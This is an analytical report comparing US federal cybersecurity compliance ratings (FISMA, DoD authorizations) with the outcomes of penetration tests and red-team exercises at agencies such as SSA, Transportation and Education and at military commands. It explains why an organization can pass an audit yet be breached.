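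Eckert attributed part of the drop from 96 to 84 to a change in scoring, which removed 21 measures that SSA had passed the year before. She said most of them concerned risk management. Removing passes lowers a percentage, but usually not by much. If every measure counted equally and nothing else changed, SSA would have needed only about 28 measures in 2014 for the change to have such a large effect. Passing 27 out of 28 is 96 percent, and taking away 21 passes leaves 6 out of 7, or 86 percent. But the 2015 evaluation covered ten areas of security, so it must have had more than seven measures. If the weights were roughly equal, the change in scoring explains only part of the drop.

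The auditors' written conclusions were much less favorable than the score. The accounting firm Grant Thornton did the FISMA audit for the agency's IG. In SSA OIG's *The Social Security Administration's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2015), the firm called the program "generally consistent" with FISMA's requirements but found weaknesses in eight of the ten areas. It judged that together these weaknesses amounted to a "significant deficiency", as it had every year since fiscal 2013. OMB reserves that term for weaknesses so serious that the agency must tell outside bodies and start fixing them immediately or almost immediately.

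Some of these weaknesses would be very useful to an intruder. SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration* (2016), the written testimony of deputy inspector general Gale Stallworth Stone, describes programmers who had unmonitored access to live systems and failures to remove former employees' access. An agency can score well despite such problems if the score mainly counts how many measures it passes, regardless of how dangerous the failures are.

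It seems fairest to call SSA a mixed case. It had a good score and testers penetrated its network, which fits the definition of a gap under the earlier rating system. But the audit that produced the score also reported a significant deficiency, which the test confirmed, so the audit was much more informative than the score.

The full results of the Homeland Security test can't have influenced the 2015 rating, which makes this case more useful than most. In September 2015 the IG's office received only a verbal briefing on the test, and Stone recalled being told that no personal data was involved. The office got the written report days before the May 2016 hearing, after learning from the committee's staff that it existed.

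The rating still depended partly on attack tests. Stone testified that Grant Thornton's own testers had also been able to see personal data, so her office already knew about the weakness. The House Oversight Committee's summary of the hearing, *Social Security Administration* (2016), adds that SSA twice failed to detect penetration tests that were designed to be noticed.

This failure may have been less or more serious than it looks. SSA's outer defenses appear to have been good, since Eckert wrote that no auditor had ever broken in from outside. But the test was probably gentler than a real attack, because SSA kept most of its major databases on old mainframes, and Homeland Security warned that testing or scanning them risked bringing them down.

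### Transportation and Education

Testers had an easier time at the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the part of the Transportation Department that oversees trucking safety. The department's IG got into its network through flaws in several web servers, using what the IG called a "basic hacker technique", according to Transport Topics' *IG Audit*. DOT OIG reported that the testers placed malware on the network undetected and gained access to 13.6 million unencrypted personal records. The IG estimated that a real theft could have cost FMCSA up to $570 million in credit monitoring, or about $42 per record.

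The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) missed the intrusion partly because it was not using detection tools that the rules required. A competent compliance review should have found that the tools were not in use, so in this case the checklist and the attack test would have led to the same fix.

The White House's report rates the Transportation Department at level 2 for fiscal 2021, with weaknesses in eight of nine domains. In its self-assessment for that year, the department also admitted that its logging was too weak for its security staff to detect and analyze threats. Its CIO rating was still "Managing Risk", both overall and for detection. As at Commerce, the department's side gave the more favorable rating, and the test supported the IG's assessment.

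FMCSA would count as a gap if its web servers had held valid authorizations to operate at the time of the test. We can't assume they did, because federal systems sometimes run without them, as the IG at the Department of Homeland Security found that same year. The only verdict we can match to this test is the failing one for FMCSA's parent department, the Department of Transportation.

The department's rating probably applied to FMCSA. Dorsey (2021) testified to Congress for the IG's office that a series of audits had found weaknesses at several of the department's agencies that could expose millions of sensitive records. He also warned that these agencies' networks were connected to the rest of the department. Land Line's *FMCSA audit used to highlight cybersecurity concerns* reports that the same weaknesses recurred at the Maritime Administration and the Volpe Center, a research center.

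In another test, at the Federal Highway Administration, the IG compromised network printers and other devices from inside but couldn't break in from outside, according to the department's response in FreightWaves' *Sensitive DOT documents found vulnerable to hackers*. The Census Bureau and SSA also kept testers out until giving them inside access, but outside testers got into FMCSA.

An older pair of reports from the Department of Transportation (DOT) fits the same pattern. In September 2013, DOT OIG (2013) reported that scans and penetration tests had found the department's central network exposed to compromise. About ten weeks later, DOT OIG's *FISMA 2013* (2013) concluded that the department had made progress but its systems remained vulnerable to significant threats. The same office wrote both reports and could draw on the first when writing the second, so their agreement isn't very surprising.

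The overlap was even greater at the Department of Education in 2015. The inspector general's employees broke into the department's main network, which handled department-wide email, printing and data, and used it to attack other systems. "We could have done anything we wanted in there," the inspector general, Kathleen Tighe, told Congress. Federal News Network reported that they roamed the network for hours and that neither the department nor Dell, the contractor that ran it, noticed them.

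This attack was part of the yearly FISMA audit. The auditors found significant weaknesses in four of the five areas they reported to OMB, and ten of their findings were repeats from earlier years. They also scanned the department from outside and found two remote-access portals that its officials didn't know about, neither of which required a second form of identification. The department's chief information officer, Danny Harris, still rated its protections at seven out of ten. He pointed out that it had never had a significant data breach and said that many of the problems had since been fixed.

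### No clean cases and one mixed case

No case therefore shows a clear gap between a rating and a test. SSA is mixed, and in four cases the rating and the test agreed. BIS shows a gap between one document and one network, but not between a rating and a test. The Interior Department, whose IG cracked many employees' passwords, doesn't count as a gap either, because its program was rated "not effective" for fiscal 2021.

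The results at Commerce and Transportation are weak evidence that the ratings work. Most large agencies fail their evaluations, so a large agency that testers penetrate will usually have a bad rating even if ratings and test results are unrelated. In fiscal 2021, 18 of the 23 large civilian agencies had failing ratings. If testers had picked two of the 23 at random, the chance of picking two failing ones would have been (18/23) × (17/22), or about 60 percent.

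To learn more, we would need tests of agencies with good ratings, including tests in which the attackers failed. Few such results are public. The inspector general of the Department of Housing and Urban Development, for example, withheld the findings of its *FY24 FISMA Penetration Test Report* as too sensitive to publish. CISA publishes accounts of some of its red-team exercises but doesn't name the organizations, so outsiders can't look up their ratings. These precautions are sensible, since a detailed report on an unrepaired network would help real attackers. But they also mean that the government could have a clear case of an agency that rated well and was then penetrated, and the public wouldn't know.

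Small agencies would be a good place to look for an agency that passed on paper and was then penetrated, because they pass much more often than large ones. The tests in the table all took place at large agencies or inside large departments. Red-teaming ten small agencies soon after they earned an "effective" rating would reveal more about how reliable the rating is than another break-in at a department that had already failed.

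## Did authorized weapon systems and military networks withstand attack tests?

They mostly didn't, although the public record rarely shows whether a particular weapon or network was authorized when testers broke into it. Military testers found serious weaknesses in nearly every major weapon program they tested between 2012 and 2017. Since then, red teams have had more trouble getting into military networks, but in 2023 they still generally succeeded once past the outer defenses.

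### The 2018 review of weapon systems

The best-known account is GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). GAO read reports of cybersecurity tests that the military ran on selected weapon systems between 2012 and 2017. It also interviewed officials from nine major programs, chosen to cover every service and several kinds of weapon, not as a representative sample. The tested systems were in the later stages of development, when a program can still fix the flaws testers find before troops receive the weapon. GAO withheld the weapons' names and many details to keep the report unclassified.

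Nearly all the major programs tested in those years had vulnerabilities that GAO calls "mission-critical". In one test, two people got into a weapon system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several teams looked up passwords on the internet, because the programs had installed commercial or open-source software without changing its default password. One team made a message appear on users' terminals telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Another could watch the operators' screens in real time and manipulate the system.

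The nine seconds matter less than they seem to. A Defense Department test official told GAO that the time it takes to break a password isn't a useful measure of security, because a determined adversary could spend months or years trying. A password that lasts a few days is hardly better against such an adversary than one that lasts a few hours.

Operators rarely noticed the testers. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". On one system, the intrusion detection software correctly flagged the testers, but its warning was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. When testers rebooted another system to imitate an attack, its operators didn't suspect anything because unexplained crashes were normal. Several systems recorded the testers' activity in logs that nobody reviewed.

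Some programs did better. One weapon system satisfactorily kept out remote attackers, who had neither an account nor physical access. It didn't keep out insiders or "near-siders", the department's word for unauthorized people who can physically reach part of a system, such as visitors touring a Navy ship. The Census Bureau and the Social Security Administration also had strong outer defenses and weak inner ones. GAO doesn't report how many weapon systems did this well, so we can't calculate a success rate.

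### Officials who trusted their controls

Many program officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never been tested for cybersecurity. Officials at one defense agency had no test results to support their confidence and instead offered a list of the security controls they had implemented.

One test report shows how such a list can mislead. The tested system had role-based access control, which limits people to the information and functions they need for their jobs. But it didn't encrypt its internal communications, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password and log in with them.

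Officials GAO spoke to said that controls are necessary but not sufficient, and that penetration test results are a better indicator of security than compliance documents. This is plausible, but GAO didn't test it directly. It didn't score each program's controls and compare the scores with the test results, so we don't know whether programs with better controls held out longer. GAO also didn't report whether testers ever attacked the systems of the agency that offered the list. The review does show that officials treated the existence of controls as proof of security at a time when testers were routinely defeating badly implemented ones.

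### Were the tests unrealistic?

Officials sometimes discounted the results of tests on their systems. Officials from one program objected that the testers had more information and access than an adversary would have. Officials from another complained that the testers had asked for details of the system's design, and argued that a test was unrealistic if the program office had to point out its own weak spots.

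The testers did have these advantages in some tests, but they also worked under restrictions that a foreign intelligence service would not.

| | Testers | A determined adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Usually a few days to a few weeks; 41 hours in one test | Months or years |
| Knowledge of the system | Sometimes design details from the program office | Whatever it can steal or work out |
| Starting access | Sometimes more than an outsider would have | Whatever it can gain, including through an insider |
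| Tools | Basic to moderate, including free software | Potentially much more advanced |
| Targets | Some contractor and classified networks were off limits | Anything it can reach |
| Parts of the weapon | Generally not industrial control systems, which run equipment such as a ship's engines | Any part |

The officials have a point about speed, since a team that starts with design documents will probably get in faster than one that has to discover the design. The one-hour break-in therefore isn't a good estimate of how long an outsider would need. But many of the results didn't depend on inside knowledge. Anyone could have found the default passwords or downloaded the free software. Scanning alone shut down parts of some systems, and one team had to stop its test for safety reasons after a scan. The testers' inside knowledge also doesn't explain why operators failed to read their logs.

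Real adversaries may have inside information too, so a tester with design documents can reasonably stand in for an attacker who has stolen them. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees realistic testing of weapons, has studied what attackers could do with data stolen from defense contractors. According to *Cybersecurity*, a chapter of DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2018, red-team members examined how an attacker could piece together information already known to be compromised.

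Test organizations and National Security Agency officials similarly told GAO that testers receive information and access so they can imitate moderate to advanced adversaries, who don't face the testers' limits on time and money. The tests were also short, and the teams looked for the easiest way in, so they tended to leave other weaknesses undiscovered. The tests therefore probably understated the danger from a hostile government, though they may have overstated the danger from a casual hacker.

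### What an authorization meant for a weapon

Weapon systems also need an authorization to operate. The program office chooses and implements the controls, and the authorizing official oversees the office's compliance with them. The Defense Department adopted its version of the Risk Management Framework in 2014. The earlier process also required many controls, but officials told GAO that the department had applied its cybersecurity policies to weapons only in the previous few years.

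The late start makes the 2012–2017 tests weaker evidence against authorization than they first appear. Test officials said that before about 2014, program offices tried to avoid cybersecurity tests, arguing that they shouldn't be evaluated on requirements they didn't have. Many of the weapons that testers took over had probably never been held to a demanding checklist. Some may also have lacked final authorization, because they were tested before fielding. GAO's review therefore contains no confirmed gap of the kind we looked for among civilian agencies.

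The checklist is also poorly suited to weapons. GAO cites a 2015 finding by the research institute RAND that the department's controls were designed for ordinary IT systems. Officials from one program said they had 21 days to install a security update but could need months to test it fully. A faulty update could be catastrophic in an aircraft or missile, rather than just inconvenient as it would be in an email system. Some weapons therefore operate with known flaws, possibly for long periods.

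DTE&A, the Pentagon office responsible for tests during development, now instructs programs to use the results of government cyber tests, including attack tests, in control assessments and authorization decisions. If officials follow this instruction, they will authorize some systems that testers have broken into, because someone has repaired the weakness or accepted it. A later reader would need to know whether the weakness was repaired or accepted.

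### What happened when red teams attacked the commands

Combatant commands are the headquarters that direct US forces in a region, such as the Indo-Pacific, or a field, such as transport. Since fiscal 2003, Congress has required DOT&E to assess their cybersecurity during major exercises. Their networks are better than unfinished weapons for comparing authorizations with attack test results, because networks in daily use should already be authorized.

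In fiscal 2018 DOT&E drew on more than 50 assessments of commands and military services. Red teams found it increasingly hard to get in or keep their access, but the office estimated that defenses weren't improving faster than potential adversaries' abilities. It also found that attackers preferred using stolen passwords and other credentials to exploiting software flaws, because using credentials was less likely to attract attention. In one assessment, a red team broke into one command's network, which allowed a second team to attack another command because the two networks had a mutual trust relationship.

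DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* covers assessments of nine commands and four services in fiscal 2023. Most had effective outer defenses, but defenses against an intruder already inside were "often lacking". Once inside, the red teams generally succeeded, although defenders at several commands had become quicker to detect and stop them.

DOT&E's findings are probably the best public evidence that military networks can be authorized and still fail attack tests. If the networks were authorized, that did not stop red teams from disrupting the missions that depended on them. But DOT&E put each command's results in a classified report. Without those results and the authorization records, we can't match a particular approval to a particular break-in, or tell whether the official who signed the approval had already accepted the weakness the red team used.

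DOT&E's newest public report, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), covers more than 70 events, only some of which were attacks. Sixteen of the events measured how cyberattacks affected missions during exercises. In another nine, teams tested the physical security of facilities, and at several sites they found weaknesses that would have let an intruder reach the computer networks. Navy ships reported more incidents when red teams attacked them, an improvement that DOT&E credits to a cyber defense team on board and to responses planned in advance.

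According to the 2025 report, red teams are "finding it harder to gain and retain access". The office gave an overall verdict for 2023 on how red teams fared once they were inside, but the 2025 report doesn't. Results for individual commands are still classified, and the report doesn't identify which commands had passed a compliance inspection. The public therefore can't tell whether the inner defenses are now as strong as the outer ones.

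When red teams find it harder to gain access, that is good evidence of better security only if the teams are at least as capable as before. In 2018 DOT&E attributed some of their difficulties to a lack of time to prepare. In 2023 it warned that the teams had lost many of their experienced members and would need years to recover. In its latest report, DOT&E again asks for more resources for them.

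DOT&E also shares the assumption behind assumed-breach tests. In its 2023 chapter, it judged that a persistent adversary was highly likely to get through any perimeter eventually. In its summary of the previous year's assessments, it went further and endorsed the view that adversaries had already breached the department's networks.

### Have newer weapons done better?

In fiscal 2025 DOT&E judged whether 12 systems were survivable, meaning able to withstand threats and keep working. It found six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable, and blamed the failures mainly on cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years it had found 40 of 132 systems survivable, or 30 percent.

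The rise from 30 to 50 percent is encouraging, but it could be due to chance. If each of the 12 systems still had a 30 percent chance of passing, six or more would pass about 12 percent of the time. The mix of systems also changes every year, and the figure isn't purely a cyber pass rate, because survivability also includes physical and electronic threats.

Missing data make the trend harder to interpret. In 10 of its 28 evaluations that year, DOT&E had too little information to judge at least one aspect of performance. It rated 10 of 26 testing efforts as inadequate or only partly adequate, and the limitations it lists include networks that were off-limits to cyber testers. DOT&E couldn't judge how well the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, the systems US Cyber Command uses for its own operations, would withstand a cyberattack.

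Staff cuts at the office since May 2025 have limited the depth and breadth of its oversight, GAO reported in June 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). If future results show fewer problems than earlier ones, the cause could be safer weapons or less testing.

### Did anyone fix what the testers found?

Authorized weapon systems and military networks often didn't withstand attack tests. In one test GAO reviewed, the program had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and the new team used the same weaknesses to take control of the system. Program officials said they had identified a solution but hadn't put it in place because of a contractor's error. In another test, the team exploited 10 vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had found.

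In a follow-up audit published in March 2020, the Pentagon's inspector general found that military organizations weren't consistently fixing the weaknesses that red teams had discovered, or recording the unfixed ones in their plans of action and milestones. When a weakness was missing from the plan, the authorizing official, who decides whether a system can keep running, couldn't weigh that risk even though a red team had found it.

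In a much better example from the fiscal 2018 report, an assessment found several vulnerabilities that could have disrupted a major command's missions. The command's leaders reported the problem to their superiors and made repairs a top priority. The command fixed every vulnerability within 60 days, and the assessment team checked the repairs. DOT&E calls this cycle "find-fix-verify". In 2023 it observed that commands almost always did better in their next assessment.

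These cases suggest that the follow-up to a test attack matters about as much as the attack itself. A command that loses to a red team but within two months repairs every flaw the test exposed may be safer than one that does slightly better and changes nothing, yet a single pass-or-fail result would rank the second command higher.

### From compliance inspections to "readiness"

The Pentagon has accepted much of the criticism of checklists. In March 2024 the headquarters that defends its networks replaced its Command Cyber Readiness Inspections with Cyber Operational Readiness Assessments. The old inspections had focused on compliance with required settings and procedures. The new assessments give more weight to weaknesses that known attack methods exploit and to how a failure would affect a unit's mission, which should direct attention to the most dangerous problems first. But they are still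 reviews by assessors, so a good result isn't evidence that a unit would detect or stop a red team.

In 2019 the Air Force introduced a "fast-track" authorization for some of its systems. The official who authorizes a system considers a baseline of security controls, a penetration test or similar threat-based assessment, and a plan for continuous monitoring. The test has no fixed pass mark, but it informs the decision, which gives the official a reason to read the results before signing.

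A more recent Air Force decision was similar. The 16th Air Force, which is responsible for cyber operations, asked DOT&E to determine the risks of a new IT service before extending it from its first few bases to the whole department. According to DOT&E's latest report, the results informed the commander's approval, but the report doesn't disclose them. We therefore can't tell whether the service withstood an attack or the commander accepted its remaining weaknesses.

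### The 2025 construct

The largest change came in September 2025, when the Pentagon announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace the Risk Management Framework. Officials had promised for months to "blow up" the old framework, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*. In its announcement, the Department of War (2025), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, criticized the framework for relying too heavily on "static checklists" and manual processes. The new construct is supposed to automate more of the work and monitor systems continuously.

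Its structure is more familiar than the announcement suggests. DOD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, the official diagram, matches each of its five phases to one or more steps of the old framework:

| New phase | Steps of the old framework |
|---|---|
| Design | Prepare, categorize the system, select controls |
| Build | Implement the controls |
| Test | Assess the controls |
| Onboard | Authorize the system |
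| Operations | Monitor the system |

The phases could still work differently in practice. Unlike a three-year-old authorization, the construct is meant to reveal new risks as they arise, through dashboards and automatic alerts, and it lets a watch officer disconnect a system that has become too dangerous. However, the diagram shows penetration testing only for "high risk systems", and reviewers still have to validate critical controls and "mandatory artifacts" (required documents). The announcement promises "threat-informed testing", but not an attack test for every system.

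The change appeared incomplete in 2026. DOT&E's March report still refers to the Risk Management Framework as one of the department's certification processes. Shery Thomas, a Navy IT official, said the biggest hurdle was getting people to stop thinking in terms of a three-year approval, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense*. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon chief information officer in charge of the construct, was moving to the White House.

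In May 2025 a defense official told Breaking Defense (2025) that the Pentagon was developing cybersecurity "scorecards" for weapon systems in the combatant commands. These could be very useful if they draw on attack tests and record whether anyone repaired the weaknesses. If they mainly count security controls, they could give commanders the same false confidence that GAO found in program offices.

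DOT&E also plans to draw more of its evidence from other stages of a weapon's development, including contractors' tests and Risk Management Framework data. This could avoid duplicate work and catch flaws when they cost less to fix. But the more DOT&E relies on a program's own security paperwork, the less it can check that paperwork independently.

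## Why can an organization pass the audit and fail the attack?

An auditor and an attacker can reach opposite verdicts on the same network for six main reasons. Ratings are averages, rules can be weaker than they look, audits cover samples, alarms only help if people respond to them, evidence goes out of date, and staff work toward whatever earns points. Some of these explanations have much better support than others. The arithmetic of averages is beyond dispute, for example, but there is little direct proof that agencies neglect real security to raise their scores.

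### An average can hide the weakness that matters

Suppose an agency has 14 of its 20 core metrics at level 4, four at level 5 and two at level 2. Its average is (14 × 4 + 4 × 5 + 2 × 2) / 20 = 4.0, the level that OMB considers effective. The four excellent scores cancel out the two poor ones. If the poor scores are for managing administrators' accounts and monitoring the network, excellent inventories and backup plans will do little to slow an intruder.

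The separate averages for each function can reveal poor scores that the overall figure hides. If the two poor scores were for the only core metrics under "detect", that function would score 2.0, and anyone who read past the overall figure would see the problem. Two poor scores in a larger group, such as "protect", would be harder to spot.

Real scores can be just as uneven. In fiscal 2025, the Small Business Administration reached the top level for incident response but only level 2 in six other domains, FedScoop reported. It failed overall, so the average didn't hide its low scores. None of the civilian cases involves an agency that passed because high scores hid the weakness that testers later used.

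The same problem arises within a single control as the number of things it has to protect grows. Suppose an agency has 1,000 accounts, and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of being weak. The chance that at least one is weak is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63

or about 63 percent, even though the agency can expect 99.9 percent of its accounts to be fine. With 10,000 accounts, a weak one is almost certain. To get the chance down to 5 percent with 1,000 accounts, the agency would have to cut the risk for each account to about one in 20,000.

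Real accounts aren't independent, so the 63 percent is only an illustration. The 814 default passwords at the Bureau of Industry and Security had a single cause. If weak accounts in the example came only in batches of ten, the chance of having any would fall to about 10 percent, but an unlucky agency would have at least ten of them. Either way, an agency can have a very high compliance percentage and still have a weak account that an attacker can use to get in.

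In 2023, CISA's red team spent about eight months testing a large federal civilian agency. In this kind of test, which CISA (2024) calls SILENTSHIELD, the testers carry out a long simulated attack, imitating a foreign government, without warning the defenders. They then help the agency improve. The agency's identity management system, which controls how people and programs log in, blocked several common ways of misusing stolen credentials, but it didn't cover every account. The testers found a file of passwords that a former employee had left on a shared drive. Two of the powerful accounts in it were outside the identity system, and nobody had changed their passwords for more than eight years. Those accounts helped the testers take over the whole Windows network. A reviewer could still have accurately reported that the agency had an identity system and that it worked.

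An attacker needs only one path, but a path usually has several steps, and a defender can block any of them. The same testers had already taken over a group of servers running the Solaris operating system, but they couldn't get from there into the Windows network because they had no passwords for it. They had to trick an employee with a phishing email instead. If a path has four steps and an attacker has a 50 percent chance at each, the whole path works only about 6 percent of the time. Layers of defense therefore help a lot, but a large, untidy network can remove most of the benefit by offering many paths. With 20 independent paths like this one, the chance that at least one works is about 72 percent.

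### A password can obey the rule and still be easy to guess

The Interior Department's inspector general, Mark Greenblatt, tested the department's password policy directly. His office obtained the department's password hashes, the scrambled versions that a network stores in place of the passwords, and tried to recover the originals. In January 2023 it reported cracking 18,174 of 85,944 passwords, or 21 percent. Greenblatt told Federal News Network that 99.99 percent of the cracked passwords had complied with the policy.

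One of the ten most common passwords was "Password1234!". It has a capital letter, lowercase letters, digits and a punctuation mark, which is all a complexity rule usually requires. The rule is supposed to make passwords hard to guess, but people tend to satisfy it in predictable ways, and attackers try those first. Greenblatt concluded that the department's complexity requirements were no longer adequate.

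The 99.99 percent figure is a little less damning than it sounds, because if the department's computers rejected passwords that broke the rule, nearly all its passwords would have complied, cracked or not. We can't tell from the figure whether the rule made passwords stronger, but following it wasn't enough to protect at least a fifth of the department's accounts. The testers also started with the hashes, which a real attacker would first have to steal. It is reasonable to assume an attacker could, since the SILENTSHIELD testers found a hash in an old backup file and quickly cracked it with a list of common words.

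The department's FISMA audit for fiscal 2021 had also examined access controls and found many problems with them. The accounting firm KPMG made 60 recommendations in the Interior Department OIG's *Independent Auditors’ Performance Audit Report on the U.S. Department of the Interior* (2022). KPMG's summary mentions missing access forms, a failure to review privileged accounts and a missing login banner, but not easily guessed passwords.

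The password test is still the best evidence for any of the six explanations, even though the department had failed that audit, because the IG measured how well passwords that met the rules withstood the test across a whole department. In the other cases, we have to infer what an auditor would have thought of the weakness.

### Attackers cross between systems that auditors examine separately

Auditors can test very small samples. In the fiscal 2025 audit of the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, the auditors ran a penetration test on one system and internal scans on three, according to GSA OIG. KPMG tested a sample of systems from 12 Interior Department bureaus and offices, then combined the results into scores for the department. It warned that the causes of the problems it found might also affect systems outside the sample.

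A sample can show what is typical, but it is a poor way to find something rare. If one of an agency's 50 systems has a dangerous flaw, auditors who pick five at random have a 10 percent chance of choosing it. They are even less likely to find a dangerous connection between two systems. Fifty systems form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, and a sample of five contains 10 of them, or less than 1 percent.

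Most of these pairs shouldn't matter in a well-divided network, because the systems in them can't reach each other. But at the agency in the SILENTSHIELD test, internal servers could connect to almost any other machine in the Windows network, whatever that machine's purpose or location.

The testers also got into other agencies, including one that was two networks away from where they started. The first agency's network had trust relationships with several partners, meaning roughly that one network accepts logins from another. The testers cracked the password of an account at one partner, but it lacked the privileges they needed to go further there. That partner had a trust relationship with another agency, where they cracked the weak password of a much more powerful account and got onto a machine.

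CISA notes that regular assessments and audits rarely identify or test these routes, because of who owns the networks, legal agreements between their owners, and limits on what vendors disclose. An IG evaluates only one agency, so no single evaluation would normally cover the whole route. But a good audit of the last agency might have caught its weak password, which would have been enough to stop the testers there.

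CISA's "rarely" is the judgment of experienced testers, not a count of audits. But the problem isn't unique to this agency, since a red team in 2018 also used one military command's network to get into another's. There is good evidence that attackers can use links between systems and that auditors' samples are small, but it is unknown how often such links are the reason a well-rated agency loses to a red team.

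### An alarm needs someone to answer it

The SILENTSHIELD testers were inside the agency's network for about five months before they announced themselves to its security operations center, the team that watches the network for attacks. The agency's EDR tools had detected and quarantined several of the testers' programs, including the one in the original phishing email, but the defenders didn't always read the alerts as part of their daily routine. The tools also missed some activity. When a bug in one of the testers' programs produced 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in an afternoon, they didn't classify it as unusual.

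The security center didn't detect the testers during this phase, and CISA describes them as undetected. However, some of the agency's system administrators noticed odd behavior on the network and investigated it for weeks without the security center's knowledge. The defenders also weren't monitoring one type of traffic that attackers can use to control machines from outside, because they believed their parent organization was doing it.

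An evaluator can easily check whether a tool is present. According to CISA, one of the policies behind the core metrics directs agencies to adopt EDR faster. The policy is sensible, but the agency in the SILENTSHIELD test could have complied with it while the testers were inside its network.

CISA made a closer comparison in tests it described in August 2026. Its red team used similar methods to attack a government body and a water utility at the same time. Both had asked for the test. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that the testers got into both with phishing emails, but only the utility noticed.

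| | Government body | Water utility |
|---|---|---|
| First break-in | Four workstations | Three workstations |
| Alerts from security software | Low and medium severity, among thousands of false alarms | Medium severity |
| Response | None that worked | Staff isolated the machines in 2, 10 and 20 minutes |
| Next stage | Testers took over the network and reached cloud accounts undetected | Testers restarted from access that the utility gave them, then took over the network and reached cloud accounts |
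| Later response | None; testers read the security staff's email to check | Staff isolated a machine that led to the network controlling the equipment |

The utility's software raised only a medium-severity alert for each break-in, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*. The government body's staff also received medium-severity alerts, but the two organizations differed in how their people responded.

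The government body had a much harder time sorting its alerts. Suppose five real alerts arrive among 5,000 false ones and the staff have time to check 100. If they choose at random, they have about a 10 percent chance of seeing any of the real ones. If they start with the most severe, they could do worse, because some of the government body's false alarms ranked above the real alerts.

Besides lacking time, the staff lacked information about their own systems. Paganini (2026) recounts in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* that they reviewed one set of real alerts but marked them as false because they couldn't work out who owned the system involved or what it was for. The organization had several security centers that used different tools and couldn't see each other's alerts. Geller (2026), in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*,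 also reports that silos and technology sprawl keep organizations from noticing attacks.

*CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (WaterISAC, 2026) attributes the utility's better result to staff who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act quickly, not to a bigger budget. WaterISAC is the water sector's information-sharing group and has an obvious interest in praising a water utility, but CISA's own explanation is similar. Two organizations are too few to separate the effect of better habits from that of a simpler network or fewer false alarms.

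Saying that the utility passed is also too generous. After restarting from inside the network, the testers took full control of it and reached every employee's cloud email. The utility had stored system passwords in readable text, and some of its accounts didn't require a second form of identification. A rule that failed any organization whose network the testers took over would have failed both organizations. But the utility had cut off the initial break-in within minutes, and a real attacker would have had to find another way in.

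Two earlier CISA tests of organizations outside this comparison fit the same explanation. One organization had what CISA (2023) called a "mature cyber posture" but never noticed the red team, even when the team tried to provoke a response. Requests for a second form of identification kept the team out of one sensitive system. The other organization, described in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, relied too heavily on tools that monitor individual computers.

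These tests are strong evidence that organizations own good tools and ignore what the tools find, but they don't show that auditors had rated those organizations well. The SILENTSHIELD test targeted a federal civilian agency, which should have had a yearly FISMA evaluation, but CISA did not name the agency, so its rating can't be looked up. The government body in the 2026 comparison may never have had a FISMA evaluation, because its sector also includes state and local governments. "Mature" was CISA's own description, not a FISMA rating.

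### Evidence gets old between audits

KPMG cautioned in its Interior audit that its results might not hold in later periods, because conditions could change or compliance could get worse. The same caution could go on every rating. KPMG did its work between May and September 2021, and the IG published the report in April 2022, so the findings were at least half a year old by the time anyone read them there.

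The Department of Veterans Affairs made a similar complaint about its fiscal 2025 audit, which its IG published in July 2026, about ten months after that fiscal year ended. The department said that the audit did "not fully reflect the current state" of its program, according to MeriTalk's *Audit Faults VA FISMA Compliance but Agency Disagrees*. It had a motive to say this because it had failed. An agency that passed would have no motive to raise the problem, even though it would have just as good a reason to doubt that its audit was still accurate.

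An organization's security can change a lot between yearly evaluations. The agency in the SILENTSHIELD test left a known flaw in a web server unfixed for three months, and the testers used it to get into the Solaris servers. They promptly told their contacts at the agency, but the fix still took more than two weeks. About two weeks after the testers got in, someone added code for exploiting the flaw to a popular hacking toolkit, so much less skilled people could carry out the attack.

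Sometimes the evidence is older than the rules allow. OPM OIG (2025) found that the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, had missed the yearly deadlines for six tests of its recovery plans. Two were for systems it classed as high value assets. Recovery plans don't keep intruders out, so the delays may not have made the agency easier to attack.

Attack tests also go out of date. A red team that finishes in March can't test a server that the agency installs in June. This is a reason to run both audits and attack tests more often, though nobody in these cases measured how quickly a rating or a test result loses its value.

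### Do organizations work toward the score?

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people treat it as a target. Federal ratings give managers an incentive to treat them that way. If the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's chief information officer was right that his repairs and retired systems earned no credit in the rating, a manager who cared only about the rating would have spent the money on something else. But he made the repairs anyway, so his case is evidence that the bad incentive exists, not that anyone acted on it.

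The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear reactors, has an "effective" FISMA rating and has also had a red-team assessment from CISA. Its account of fiscal 2025 cites the rating as evidence of its cybersecurity maturity. Any agency that had passed might do the same, and citing the rating doesn't show that the NRC neglected anything the rating doesn't cover. A detailed public result from the red team would be more useful, because the NRC is a named agency with a passing rating.

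The best evidence that defenders adapt to a test comes from an attack test. Before SILENTSHIELD, the agency's defenders were used to catching internal red teams that relied on particular methods. When CISA's team used different ones, it got around nearly all of their detection rules. The defenders had adapted to the attackers they practiced against, probably without intending to game the exercise, since people naturally write rules for the attacks they have seen. So attack tests have a version of the same problem as checklists, at least when the testers are predictable.

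It is plausible that ratings distort what agencies do, but the evidence is thin. Showing it would require a study that compares an agency's spending and staff time before and after a metric changed.

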